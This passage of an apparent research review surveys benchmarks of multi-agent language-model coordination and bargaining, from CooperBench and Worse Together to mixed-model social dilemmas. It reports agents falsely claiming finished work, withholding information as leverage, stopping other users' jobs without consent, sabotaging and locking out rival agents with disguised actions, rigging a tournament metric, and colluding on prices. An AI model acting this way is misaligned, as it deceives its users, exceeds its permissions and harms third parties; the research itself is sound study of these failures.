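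| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

None of the models deadlocked less often than agents that moved at random, although GPT-5.2 may have matched them, since each condition had only 20 to 30 runs. Groups of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still ate about 50% more than the random group. Taking turns solved the deadlock problem for most models, because each agent could see what had already happened before it moved. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs because its agents spent so much time waiting that they ran out of steps.

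Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. A single round of messages before each move made almost no difference, with deadlock at 87%, but three rounds reduced deadlock to zero. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at once, so the plans can clash just as the moves would have, and no agent can respond before acting. Showing agents the last few steps had no detectable effect.

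A one-paragraph rule also eliminated deadlock, without any messages. Under this rule, even-numbered agents grab the right fork first and odd-numbered agents grab the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one who misses it holds nothing, which leaves a fork free for someone else. Asking agents to think about what the others would do cut deadlock to 5%. This fits the ball-collecting task, where even poor predictions helped agents make different choices.

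With ten agents instead of five, deadlock fell from 90% to 10%, because the agents were much less likely to all be holding exactly one fork. A larger group can therefore make coordination easier in some cases. All five models date from 2025, and the tests of messages and prompts used only one of them.

### Keeping commitments

Programming is a harder test because agents have to build on work they cannot see. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same open-source program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. When they finished, software merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but the reference solutions conflicted in 77% of the 652 tasks, so the agents usually had to plan around each other. For comparison, *CooperBench* also gave both features to a single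 agent.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Pair's result as a share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3 30B | 41 | 30 | 73% |

Every model did worse when two agents worked together than when one worked alone. Qwen3 30B's success rate fell by the smallest share, but it was already low with one agent. In a small test with 46 easier tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

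To find out why, Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%):** an agent knew its partner's plans but worked as if the partner's code would not be there.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
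- **Communication (26%):** agents did not share information or answer questions. One asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply.

The percentages are rough, since they rest on judgements about a small number of runs. The categories are still useful because different kinds of failure need different remedies. More messages might help with an unanswered question, but not with a false report that work is finished, because the partner had no access to the other copy of the code and could not check the report.

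Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, yet turning messaging off made no clear difference to their success rate. Messages did reduce conflicts when the software merged the two sets of changes. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the conflict rate was 29%, compared with 52% otherwise. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't ensure the code will work. In one failed task, the agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code should use.

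The gap between single agents and pairs persists in at least one newer model. *Relic* (2026) reports that, on 47 pairs of features, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded 26 times and an ordinary pair only 13 times. A pair running the same model with Relic, a system for organising agents as peers, succeeded 28 times, more than twice as many as the ordinary pair but only two more than the single agent.

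Teams can also beat single agents when someone else has divided the work. In *TeamBench* (2026), each agent has a separate role and workspace. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 percentage points higher than one agent alone, and teams of GPT-5.4 scored 15.6 points higher. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model both alone and in a team, gained only 2.2 points, from 35.6% to 37.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 4.4 points lower in a team than alone. Models that did poorly alone tended to gain more, perhaps because fixed roles led them to do some of the planning and checking they would otherwise have skipped.

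### Long tasks with different roles

Even with fixed roles, agents have to keep track of one another as they work. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game for 25 to 55 rounds. Each agent had its own skills, equipment and starting position, and saw only its surroundings and the team's chat. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths make weapons from the bars. If the coal doesn't arrive, the smelter and smiths have to wait.

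Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the 100 main tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. Stronger models were available when the benchmark appeared in September 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can do.

Shu and colleagues also report that even with the best model, less than a third of the teams' actions contributed to success. The figure is low mostly because the teams failed nearly half of their tasks, and every action in a failed task counts as useless. In the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash teams completed, about 61% of actions contributed.

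Comparisons with other set-ups help show where the difficulty lies. The results in the table are for Gemini 3 Flash, except those for the random agents, which used no model.

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agents act at random | 5.7% |
| Team follows a written plan, without messages | 17.6% |
| Team without a plan or messages | 22.9% |
| One agent has all the roles and equipment | 28.6% |
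| Team with messages | 52.0% |
| Team with one agent that sees all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |

Without messages, the team did worse than a single agent. A plan written by people didn't make up for the lack of messages, probably because the agents couldn't revise it when one of them fell behind. Messages more than doubled the team's success rate, unlike in CooperBench, where they made no clear difference. One likely reason is that a game agent can act on a message such as "I have the coal", whereas a coding agent has to fit its code to work it has never seen.

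A coordinating agent raised success only to 60%, so much of the remaining difficulty must come from something other than coordination, such as long-term planning. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because most of the comparison figures are consistent with having been calculated on a subset of 35 tasks, on which ordinary teams scored 54.3%.

Agents that sent more messages did not necessarily work together better. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task, Gemini 3 Flash sent 11, and DeepSeek R1-70B sent 7.5. On average, the DeepSeek agents did not send their first message until the fifth round. Shu and colleagues examined 61 faulty messages from Gemini 3 Flash and found that 23 were out of date or redundant. In one case, an agent asked whether the wizard had the sticks for a staff that the wizard had already made. Another ten messages confused the agents' roles, and seven announced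 too early that the task was finished.

Newer models can also be good at a task without being good at coordination. In a survival-style game from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 earned high rewards for basic tasks but much lower rewards for coordination. On the hardest coordination setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to matching agents that had trained on the game for a billion steps. On *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of robots, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 performed almost as well in teams of four as in pairs, while weaker models declined more sharply.

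### When helping is free

In all of these tests, an agent might fail to help because it doesn't know how. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game so simple that such failures should be easy to recognise. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what, and agents could make as many requests as they liked. An agent kept a copy of any piece it sent, so it lost nothing by sharing.

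Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. The best strategy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that followed this strategy completed 204 tasks per game. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17% of that), while the less capable o3-mini completed 103 (50%). Across the eight models, all from 2025, general capability had no clear relationship with performance, though eight models are too few to rule one out.

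Agents could score low because they were unwilling to share information or because they were bad at asking for it and submitting tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents still had to send the information, so a low score pointed to unwillingness. A low score pointed to inability when software answered all the requests, because the agents only had to ask for information and submit tasks. The table gives each result as a share of the simple program's 204 tasks.

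| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

When replies were automated, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. It did badly only when it depended on other copies of itself to share information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but did the rest of the job poorly.

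o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17% when requests were automated, even though automation should have made the game easier. The agents still had to submit their own tasks in this condition, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of those it could have completed, compared with 95% when nothing was automated. The large number of automatic requests may have distracted or confused it. The test therefore doesn't separate unwillingness from inability as cleanly as it was meant to.

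The agents' written reasoning supports this distinction. Yadav and colleagues searched it for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39.3% of o3's entries but only 0.1% of o3-mini's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the agents had nothing to bargain for, since they had the same goal and lost nothing by sharing information. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal why a model acts as it does, but o3's matches its behaviour. There is little sign that o3-mini withheld information deliberately.

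Yadav and colleagues tried three changes. Spelling out the best strategy roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Hiding the other agents' revenue, public notices and each agent's own earlier reasoning helped most models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. Competition over revenue may therefore have been part of the problem, but all three were hidden at once, so the effect of hiding revenue can't be isolated. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of the payment for a task, nearly tripled o3's output to 100 tasks, about as many as o3-mini completed without a bonus.

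## What happens when agents serve people with different goals

Unlike the agents in Yadav and colleagues' game, agents that act for different people often have something to bargain over. They may all prefer some agreement to none but disagree about which is best, and an agent that concedes too easily serves its user poorly.

### From coordination to bargaining

Suppose two agents have to book the same evening for a dinner between their users. Evening A is worth 2 to the first user and 1 to the second, while evening B is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If the agents book different evenings, the dinner doesn't happen and both users get nothing.

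| | Second agent picks A | Second agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent picks B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, as in the stag hunt. But the two hunters agree that the stag is better, whereas these agents prefer different evenings. An agent can therefore know that its partner wants to coordinate and still not know which evening to pick.

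There is also an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. If the second agent picks A with probability q, the first expects 2q from picking A and 1 − q from picking B. The two are equal when q is one third, and only then is the first agent willing to leave its choice to chance. The same calculation for the second agent shows that the first must pick A two thirds of the time. Each agent therefore picks its own user's favourite two times in three, and the chance that they match is:

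(2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9

Each user gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 that users get when their agent yields. Most of the failures happen because both agents insist. This equilibrium is especially relevant to copies of one model because it is the only one in which both agents follow the same rule for when to insist. The agents need something to distinguish them if one is to insist and the other yield. A coin toss that both could see would be enough, and would give each user 1.5 on average.

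The stakes may also be unequal. Suppose evening A is worth 10 to the first user instead of 2, so the two users together get 11 from A and only 3 from B. In the randomised equilibrium, the first agent still picks A two thirds of the time, because that probability depends on the second user's payoffs, which have not changed. The second agent now picks B ten times in eleven. They agree on A only 6% of the time and on B 30% of the time. Real agents might well do better, since an agent that knew how much the evening mattered to the other user could choose to yield, although its own user's payoffs give it no reason to.

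Cooperation gets harder when only a user's own agent knows how much the choice matters to that user. Suppose the users still want different evenings. Each user's favourite is worth either 2 or 10 to them, with equal chances, and the other evening is worth 1. The agents agree to compare how much each user values their favourite, pick the evening with the higher value, and toss a coin if the values are equal.

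An agent whose user has the smaller need can expect 1.25 if both agents are honest, and 1.75 if it claims the larger need while the other stays honest. Overstating also helps if the other agent always claims the larger need, raising the average from 1 to 1.5. But if both agents always claim the larger need, the coin decides every case, and each user's average over both levels of need falls from 4.5 to 3.5. The agents' coordination problem has led to a prisoner's dilemma over how they report their users' needs.

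### The design of *Worse Together*

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested agents in situations where users compete for something but can compromise. Some products already create such situations. In a blog post about the study, Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add items to one group order.

The study has 77 scenarios in four environments.

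| Environment | Users | What they share | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 4–16 researchers | Tokens for jobs that run overnight | 25 |
| Merge queue | 4 programmers | Machines that test code before a release | 3 |
| Clinic | 17–52 callers | A fully booked calendar | 24 |
| Personal assistant | 4, 8 or 16 people | A group order or booking | 25 |

In each scenario, Paliskara and colleagues compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that receives every user's request and acts for all of them, with two kinds of team in which each user has a separate agent. The agents can message one another in a *peer-to-peer team* but not in a *silent team*. They ran most scenarios 20 times in each arrangement, on up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

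Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks that one current model could handle for one user, so failures would reflect poor coordination rather than a lack of skill. Peer-to-peer teams did worse than coordinators in all four environments, including the clinic and personal-assistant scenarios.

### Sharing a compute budget

In one of the compute-budget scenarios, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget for the night is 100 million.

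| Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user said |
|---|---|---|
| 40 checks for a product launch | 72 million | Executives will review the results on Monday |
| 10 experiments for a paper | 54 million | The later ones add less than the first few |
| 40 routine software tests | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| A build in two stages | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

All the jobs start automatically within the first 25 minutes, so the agents can't save the budget by waiting. At their planned speeds, the jobs would use a total of 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Each user's jobs need about 15 hours, so almost none would finish, and unfinished jobs score nothing. To get a good result, an agent has to stop some jobs early, either its own user's or someone else's.

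The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the value the best possible plan would achieve. The agents don't see the jobs' values and have to infer them from what the users say. The averages below cover teams of all sizes.

| Model | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Teams that didn't exchange messages did little better than agents that let every job run. Messages helped a lot, but the peer-to-peer teams still achieved less than half as much as the coordinators. In larger teams, many agents never acted.

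The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice between a team of agents and a single coordinator. A team of Opus 5 agents did roughly as well as a Sonnet 5 coordinator, although the comparison is slightly uneven because technical errors removed three scenarios from Opus 5's results. Even with no other agent to disagree with, the Opus 5 coordinator lost more than a third of the available value.

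### Interference and unequal outcomes

Any agent could stop any job on the cluster, including another user's. The system recorded who stopped each job but didn't require the owner's permission. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another copy of Sonnet 5 judged whether the owner's agent had agreed, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human judgements.

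Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because some users' jobs had to stop before any could finish. A high group score can therefore include outcomes that individual users would object to, such as a stranger's agent cancelling their experiments overnight.

Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly the users' results were spread, using the Jain index. For four users with results x₁ to x₄, the index is:

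(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)² ÷ (4 × (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²))

The evenness score equals 1 if all four users do equally well, 0.5 if two do equally well and the others get nothing, and 0.25 if only one gets anything. In the four-user scenarios, Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. The comparison leaves out runs in which all four users got nothing, because those results are even but useless.

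Equal results aren't necessarily fair. The owner of the two-stage build said Friday would be fine, so giving that build the same priority as the launch checks would even out the results but ignore what the users asked for.

### Competing for a place in a release

In the merge queue, four users each want a faulty piece of code fixed and added to a shared program before a release deadline. Every change must first pass tests on one or two shared machines. In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes of testing on a single machine but only 105 minutes are available, so the best plan is to leave one out.

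The users' messages make it fairly clear how urgent each change is. The first closes a security hole that the company will announce the next morning. The second fixes a fault that is delaying two customers' launches, and the third stops files from being corrupted. The last corrects examples in the documentation for a tutorial planned for later that month.

Across the three scenarios, peer-to-peer teams achieved an average of 81% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. In the hardest scenario, the teams achieved 65% and 55%, while both coordinators achieved 79%.

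The teams mostly struggled with priorities. Paliskara and colleagues compared every pair of changes that made it into the release. The more valuable change had gone first in 97–100% of pairs under a coordinator, but in only 19–49% in the teams. A random order would get about half right. The queue was first come, first served, so one possible reason is that less important fixes were ready sooner.

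Yet the agents had a shared goal, at least in their notes, of getting the most valuable set of changes into the release and letting the least critical one slip. Each agent had heard from only one user, though.

### Separating incentives from information

The teams may have done worse because each agent put its own user first, because each agent had less information than a coordinator has, or both.

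In the compute-budget example, the coordinator's first message described all four sets of jobs and how much each user needed theirs. The agent in charge of the launch checks received only its own user's request. It could see everyone's jobs and their costs on a dashboard, but not how much the other users needed them. To find out, it had to ask the other agents, which might not reply or might exaggerate.

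The agents' incentives are also less clear than they look. The coordinator's message ended with "Do your best for everyone", but the team agents had only a request from their user and no instruction to put that user first. Huynh and colleagues saw that a lot can depend on the goal a model assumes in the collective-risk game when the prompt doesn't state one, and the same may be true here.

In the compute-budget and merge-queue scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues included a fourth arrangement in which one user owned all the jobs and one agent ran them. Comparing this with the coordinator arrangement isolates the effect of having several users with competing requests. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of giving each user a separate agent, because both arrangements have only one agent.

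Some variations on the merge queue come closer. In one, every agent received a written charter asking the team to treat the four changes as a single release and agree early on an order that put the most valuable work per minute of testing first. This gave the agents more of a common goal but left the users' messages scattered. In another, every agent learned the release manager's order of priority. These are the results for the hardest scenario.

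| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peer-to-peer team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a charter | 81% | 58% |
| Team that knows the manager's order | 97% | 67% |
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |

With the charter, Opus 5 agents did about as well as a coordinator, which suggests that their goals had been part of the problem. The charter barely helped Sonnet 5 in this scenario, and it did not clearly help either model in the two easier scenarios. The charter also contained practical advice on how to run a queue, so it changed more than the agents' goals.

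The manager's order helped Opus 5 even more, but it did more than add information. Someone with authority had already made the decision, so the agents had little left to bargain over. The coordinator never received this order, so its 79% can't be compared directly with the 97%. Each scenario was also run only five times.

Another variation hints that agents don't always overstate their users' needs. Paliskara and colleagues added a rule to the charter that defined value by the consequences the user had described, and warned agents not to use the code's history to argue for moving their own change down the order. The warning suggests that some agents had been arguing against their own users, the opposite of what the bargaining example would lead us to expect. With this rule, Opus 5 teams reached 100% in the hardest scenario, but Sonnet 5 teams reached only 59%.

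A cleaner test would vary the goals and the information separately, in four versions of the same team.

| | Each agent has its own user's request | Each agent has every user's request |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal: serve its own user** | Different goals, scattered facts | Different goals, shared facts |
| **Goal: serve all the users** | Shared goal, scattered facts | Shared goal, shared facts |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of goals, and comparing the columns would show the effect of information. All four versions are necessary because the two effects may depend on each other. Knowing every user's needs might help a lot when agents share a goal, but hardly at all when each agent uses that knowledge to argue for its own user. If the team with a shared goal and shared facts still did worse than a coordinator, the remaining gap would come from having several decision-makers.

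The tools, messages and total amount of computing should stay the same throughout. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) takes this approach to a different question, keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets constant across 260 configurations and varying only the model and how the agents were organised.

Such a test would take a lot of compute at full scale, since one pass through 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5 peer-to-peer teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens. The merge queue has only three scenarios, so it would be a sensible place to start.

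One study gives reason to expect that some gap would remain. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) compared single agents with teams that worked on one shared task, such as software for spotting patients with sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's. Jones found that this diffusion of responsibility accounts for much of the difference in safety. The study didn't measure the value of finished work, but agents could easily neglect a shared budget in a similar way if none of them regards it as its job.

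### How good a benchmark is the coordinator?

A coordinator still has to decide whose request comes first. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe this as choosing, from the actions that the rules allow, the one with the highest value of:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is how good the action is for the first user, w₁ is that user's priority, and so on. If the first user's priority is twice the second's, the agent should accept a small loss for the second user to avoid a slightly larger loss for the first. Someone has to tell the agent these priorities or give it a way to infer them.

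Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, each serving several users as their only agent. In one task, a chief executive wants to halt work on a new model while an engineer wants to continue it, and the agent has to work out whose instructions to follow. The models did much worse when users' requests conflicted, even though the rules stated who had more authority. The coordinator's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a group of users could get.

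The coordinator in *Worse Together* also had unusually helpful users. One said her work could wait until Friday, and another said his tests were routine. If they had expected to compete with the other users, they might have described everything as urgent. A coordinator that believed them would have had the same problem as the two agents comparing needs before the dinner. Replacing several agents with one removes the bargaining, but the users still have a reason to exaggerate.

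Coordinators still had an advantage in these experiments, but it could shrink among users who have learned how the system sets priorities. The group score also doesn't show whether a particular user would have been better off with a separate agent, which someone choosing between the two arrangements would want to know.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the scenarios of *Worse Together*, each user could get part of what they wanted. Anthropic tested a harsher conflict, inspired by something it had seen in a real deployment. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program, stored on a shared machine, in a different programming language. The agents didn't know at first that the others existed.

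At most one agent could carry out its instructions. An agent that gave way had to abandon its task, whereas in the dinner example a user whose agent gives way still gets 1. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model and sorted them by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part |
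| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The four hours ran out first |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours, while dozens remained unresolved with each of the two older models.

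These figures cover only how each episode ended, so an episode counted as a truce may have included an attack. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. Some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can resort to force more quickly.

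The incompatible instructions don't fully explain the fighting. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in, even though their instructions still conflicted. So this experiment also mixes differing goals with missing information. Telling each agent about the others' instructions from the start would show how much of the sabotage came from the misunderstanding.

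The results are also a poor guide to how often such conflicts occur. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) notes that the researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and gave every agent full control of the shared machine. Agents without the permissions needed to lock others out could not win that way.

### When a truce serves the agents but not their users

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing how well the program performed in each language, with the winner taking over the project. The agent assigned to Rust expected to win, and it looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and stopped following their users' instructions.

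*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed for two of the three users. In the agents' defence, two users were bound to be disappointed, and a tournament does less damage than four hours of sabotage. But the agents could have stopped fighting without choosing a winner, by leaving the program alone and asking their users, as agents in other episodes did.

The tournament's design also assumed that performance was what mattered. A user might want the program in Go because their team knows Go, and then a faster Rust version would be no use. An agent given only the instruction, without the reason for it, will have difficulty judging whether to trade it away.

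Sometimes an agreement serves the agents' users at the expense of everyone else. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public listing to match each other's prices to the penny. The sellers these agents represent would benefit, but their customers would pay more.

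Whether a concession serves a user depends largely on what they have authorised their agent to give up. In the compute-budget example, the owner of the routine tests told his agent to "drop as many as you need and tell me which". If his agent cancels all 40 tests so that the launch checks can run, it has done what he asked, as long as it tells him which ones it dropped. The owner of the launch checks wrote that she would "rather hear the tradeoff tonight than discover it at 9am". If her agent made the same concession and she only learned of it in the morning, it would have failed her, even though the concession might help the other agents just as much.

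## How mixed populations of agents change each other's behaviour

Agents can behave differently even when their users want the same thing. They may run on different models, follow different strategies, or be more or less willing to cooperate. Tests in which a model plays only with copies of itself can't show the effects of these differences. A model that cooperates with its copies may take advantage of a different partner, or lose out to one.

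### Cooperation that depends on what others do

A conditional cooperator cooperates if enough others do. Suppose each of four agents has a threshold, the number of other agents it must see cooperating before it joins in. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first agent cooperates unprompted, then the second joins, then the third and then the fourth. If the second agent's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first agent cooperates.

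| Thresholds | Average | Agents that end up cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

A group's average threshold is a poor predictor of its behaviour. Two of these groups have the same average but opposite outcomes, and the group with the lowest average never starts cooperating.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) developed this model to explain events such as riots and strikes. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, one person breaks a window, a second joins in, and eventually everyone riots. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, nobody joins the first person, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. If a share r of the crowd has joined, the share that will have joined by the next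 step is F(r), the proportion of people whose threshold is r or lower. This share stops changing when F(r) = r.

Granovetter's simple version assumes that nobody leaves the riot. Agents in a repeated game can stop cooperating as well as start, so the first round matters more. If the agents with thresholds 0, 2, 2 and 3 all cooperate in round one, each sees three others cooperating and they all continue. The same group can therefore settle with one cooperator or four.

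An agent that always cooperates could also start a cascade. If one joined the group with thresholds 0, 2, 2 and 3, the group would start with two cooperators, enough for everyone else to follow. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran a ten-player public goods game in which up to two players were simple programs that always contributed everything, and the rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without the programs, agents typically began by contributing about 55% of their tokens, and this share fell by about three percentage points a round. With one program, the share almost stopped falling, and with two it rose slightly.

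The effect didn't last. After ten rounds, Hu and colleagues had each agent play a single round with nine strangers, and having played with the generous programs made no clear difference to how much it gave. They conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting it. But a conditional cooperator would also have stopped, because it had no evidence that the strangers would contribute, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

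### One model as a minority among another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put different models in the same group and compared their payoffs. Each group had five agents and played ten rounds. In every round, the agents privately made a plan, took turns to announce what they would do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The instructions told them to maximise their own outcome. There were six games:

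- **Diner's dilemma:** five diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish.
- **El Farol bar:** going to the bar pays 10 if at most two agents go and −5 if more do. Staying at home pays nothing.
- **Tragedy of the commons:** each agent catches up to five fish, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- **Volunteer's dilemma:** a volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5.
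- **Public goods:** each agent has five tokens, and the marginal return is 0.3.
- **Weakest link:** each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and receives three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own.

The table shows how much more or less a single agent earned per round than the four agents of another model, when the single agent announced first. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

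| Minority and majority | Diner's | El Farol | Commons | Volunteer | Public goods | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPT | −1.55 | +1.71 | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| Llama among Claude | −2.60 | +1.22 | −0.67 | −0.62 | −0.36 | +0.16 |
| GPT among Llama | +1.55 | +1.24 | +0.76 | +0.46 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Claude among Llama | +4.04 | +7.36 | +1.50 | +0.51 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
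| GPT among Claude | 0.00 | −1.93 | −0.57 | +0.12 | +0.34 | −0.05 |
| Claude among GPT | 0.00 | +3.66 | +0.28 | −0.29 | +0.02 | −0.08 |

Whether being in the minority hurts an agent depends on the model and the game. GPT and Claude gained from being a minority among Llamas, while Llama mostly lost when it was the minority. An exception was the El Farol game, where a lone Llama did better than both other models.

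In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to a diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each has a reason to order it. But if all five do, each ends up with 2, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap dish. Groups of five Llama agents almost always ordered the cheap dish and averaged 2.99, while groups of GPT or Claude agents averaged 2.00.

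A lone Llama among four GPT agents averaged a payoff of 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Because all five split the bill equally, their orders can be inferred from their payoffs, which are consistent with the GPT agents always ordering the expensive dish and the Llama ordering the cheap one about 31% of the time. Among four Claude agents, the Llama averaged 0.02, which implies that it ordered the cheap dish about 52% of the time. The Llama adapted to its partners, but it still ordered the cheap dish often enough to subsidise their meals.

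Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama seems to treat a promise to order the cheap dish as a commitment, while GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding. The Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else's promises, which supports this explanation. But every condition included announcements, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap they caused. It would also be odd for Llama to take promises literally, because Llamas in groups of their own broke their announcements 98% of the time, usually by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

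In one result that doesn't fit the pattern, two Llama agents grouped with three GPT agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents did. The GPT agents would have had to order the cheap dish about 90% of the time to produce that gap, but they almost never ordered it in the other groups where they were the majority, so the figure may be a mistake.

In the El Farol game, a mixed group did better than a uniform one because the agents made different choices. Five Llamas nearly always stayed at home and earned about nothing, even though two of them could have gone to the bar and earned 10 each. A lone Claude among Llamas went often enough to average 7.40, and the Llamas lost nothing. In the diner's dilemma, by contrast, a lone Claude averaged 5.99 and the four Llamas averaged about 1.95, roughly 1 less than they would have earned among themselves.

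Honest communication did not always bring cooperation either. When Claude and GPT played the diner's dilemma together, both first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

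### Mixed groups facing a shared loss

In the collective-risk game, players may lose what they have left if the group misses a shared target. Most models responded to their partners but hardly to the level of risk. Huynh and colleagues also mixed two different models in six-player groups, testing every split from one and five to five and one.

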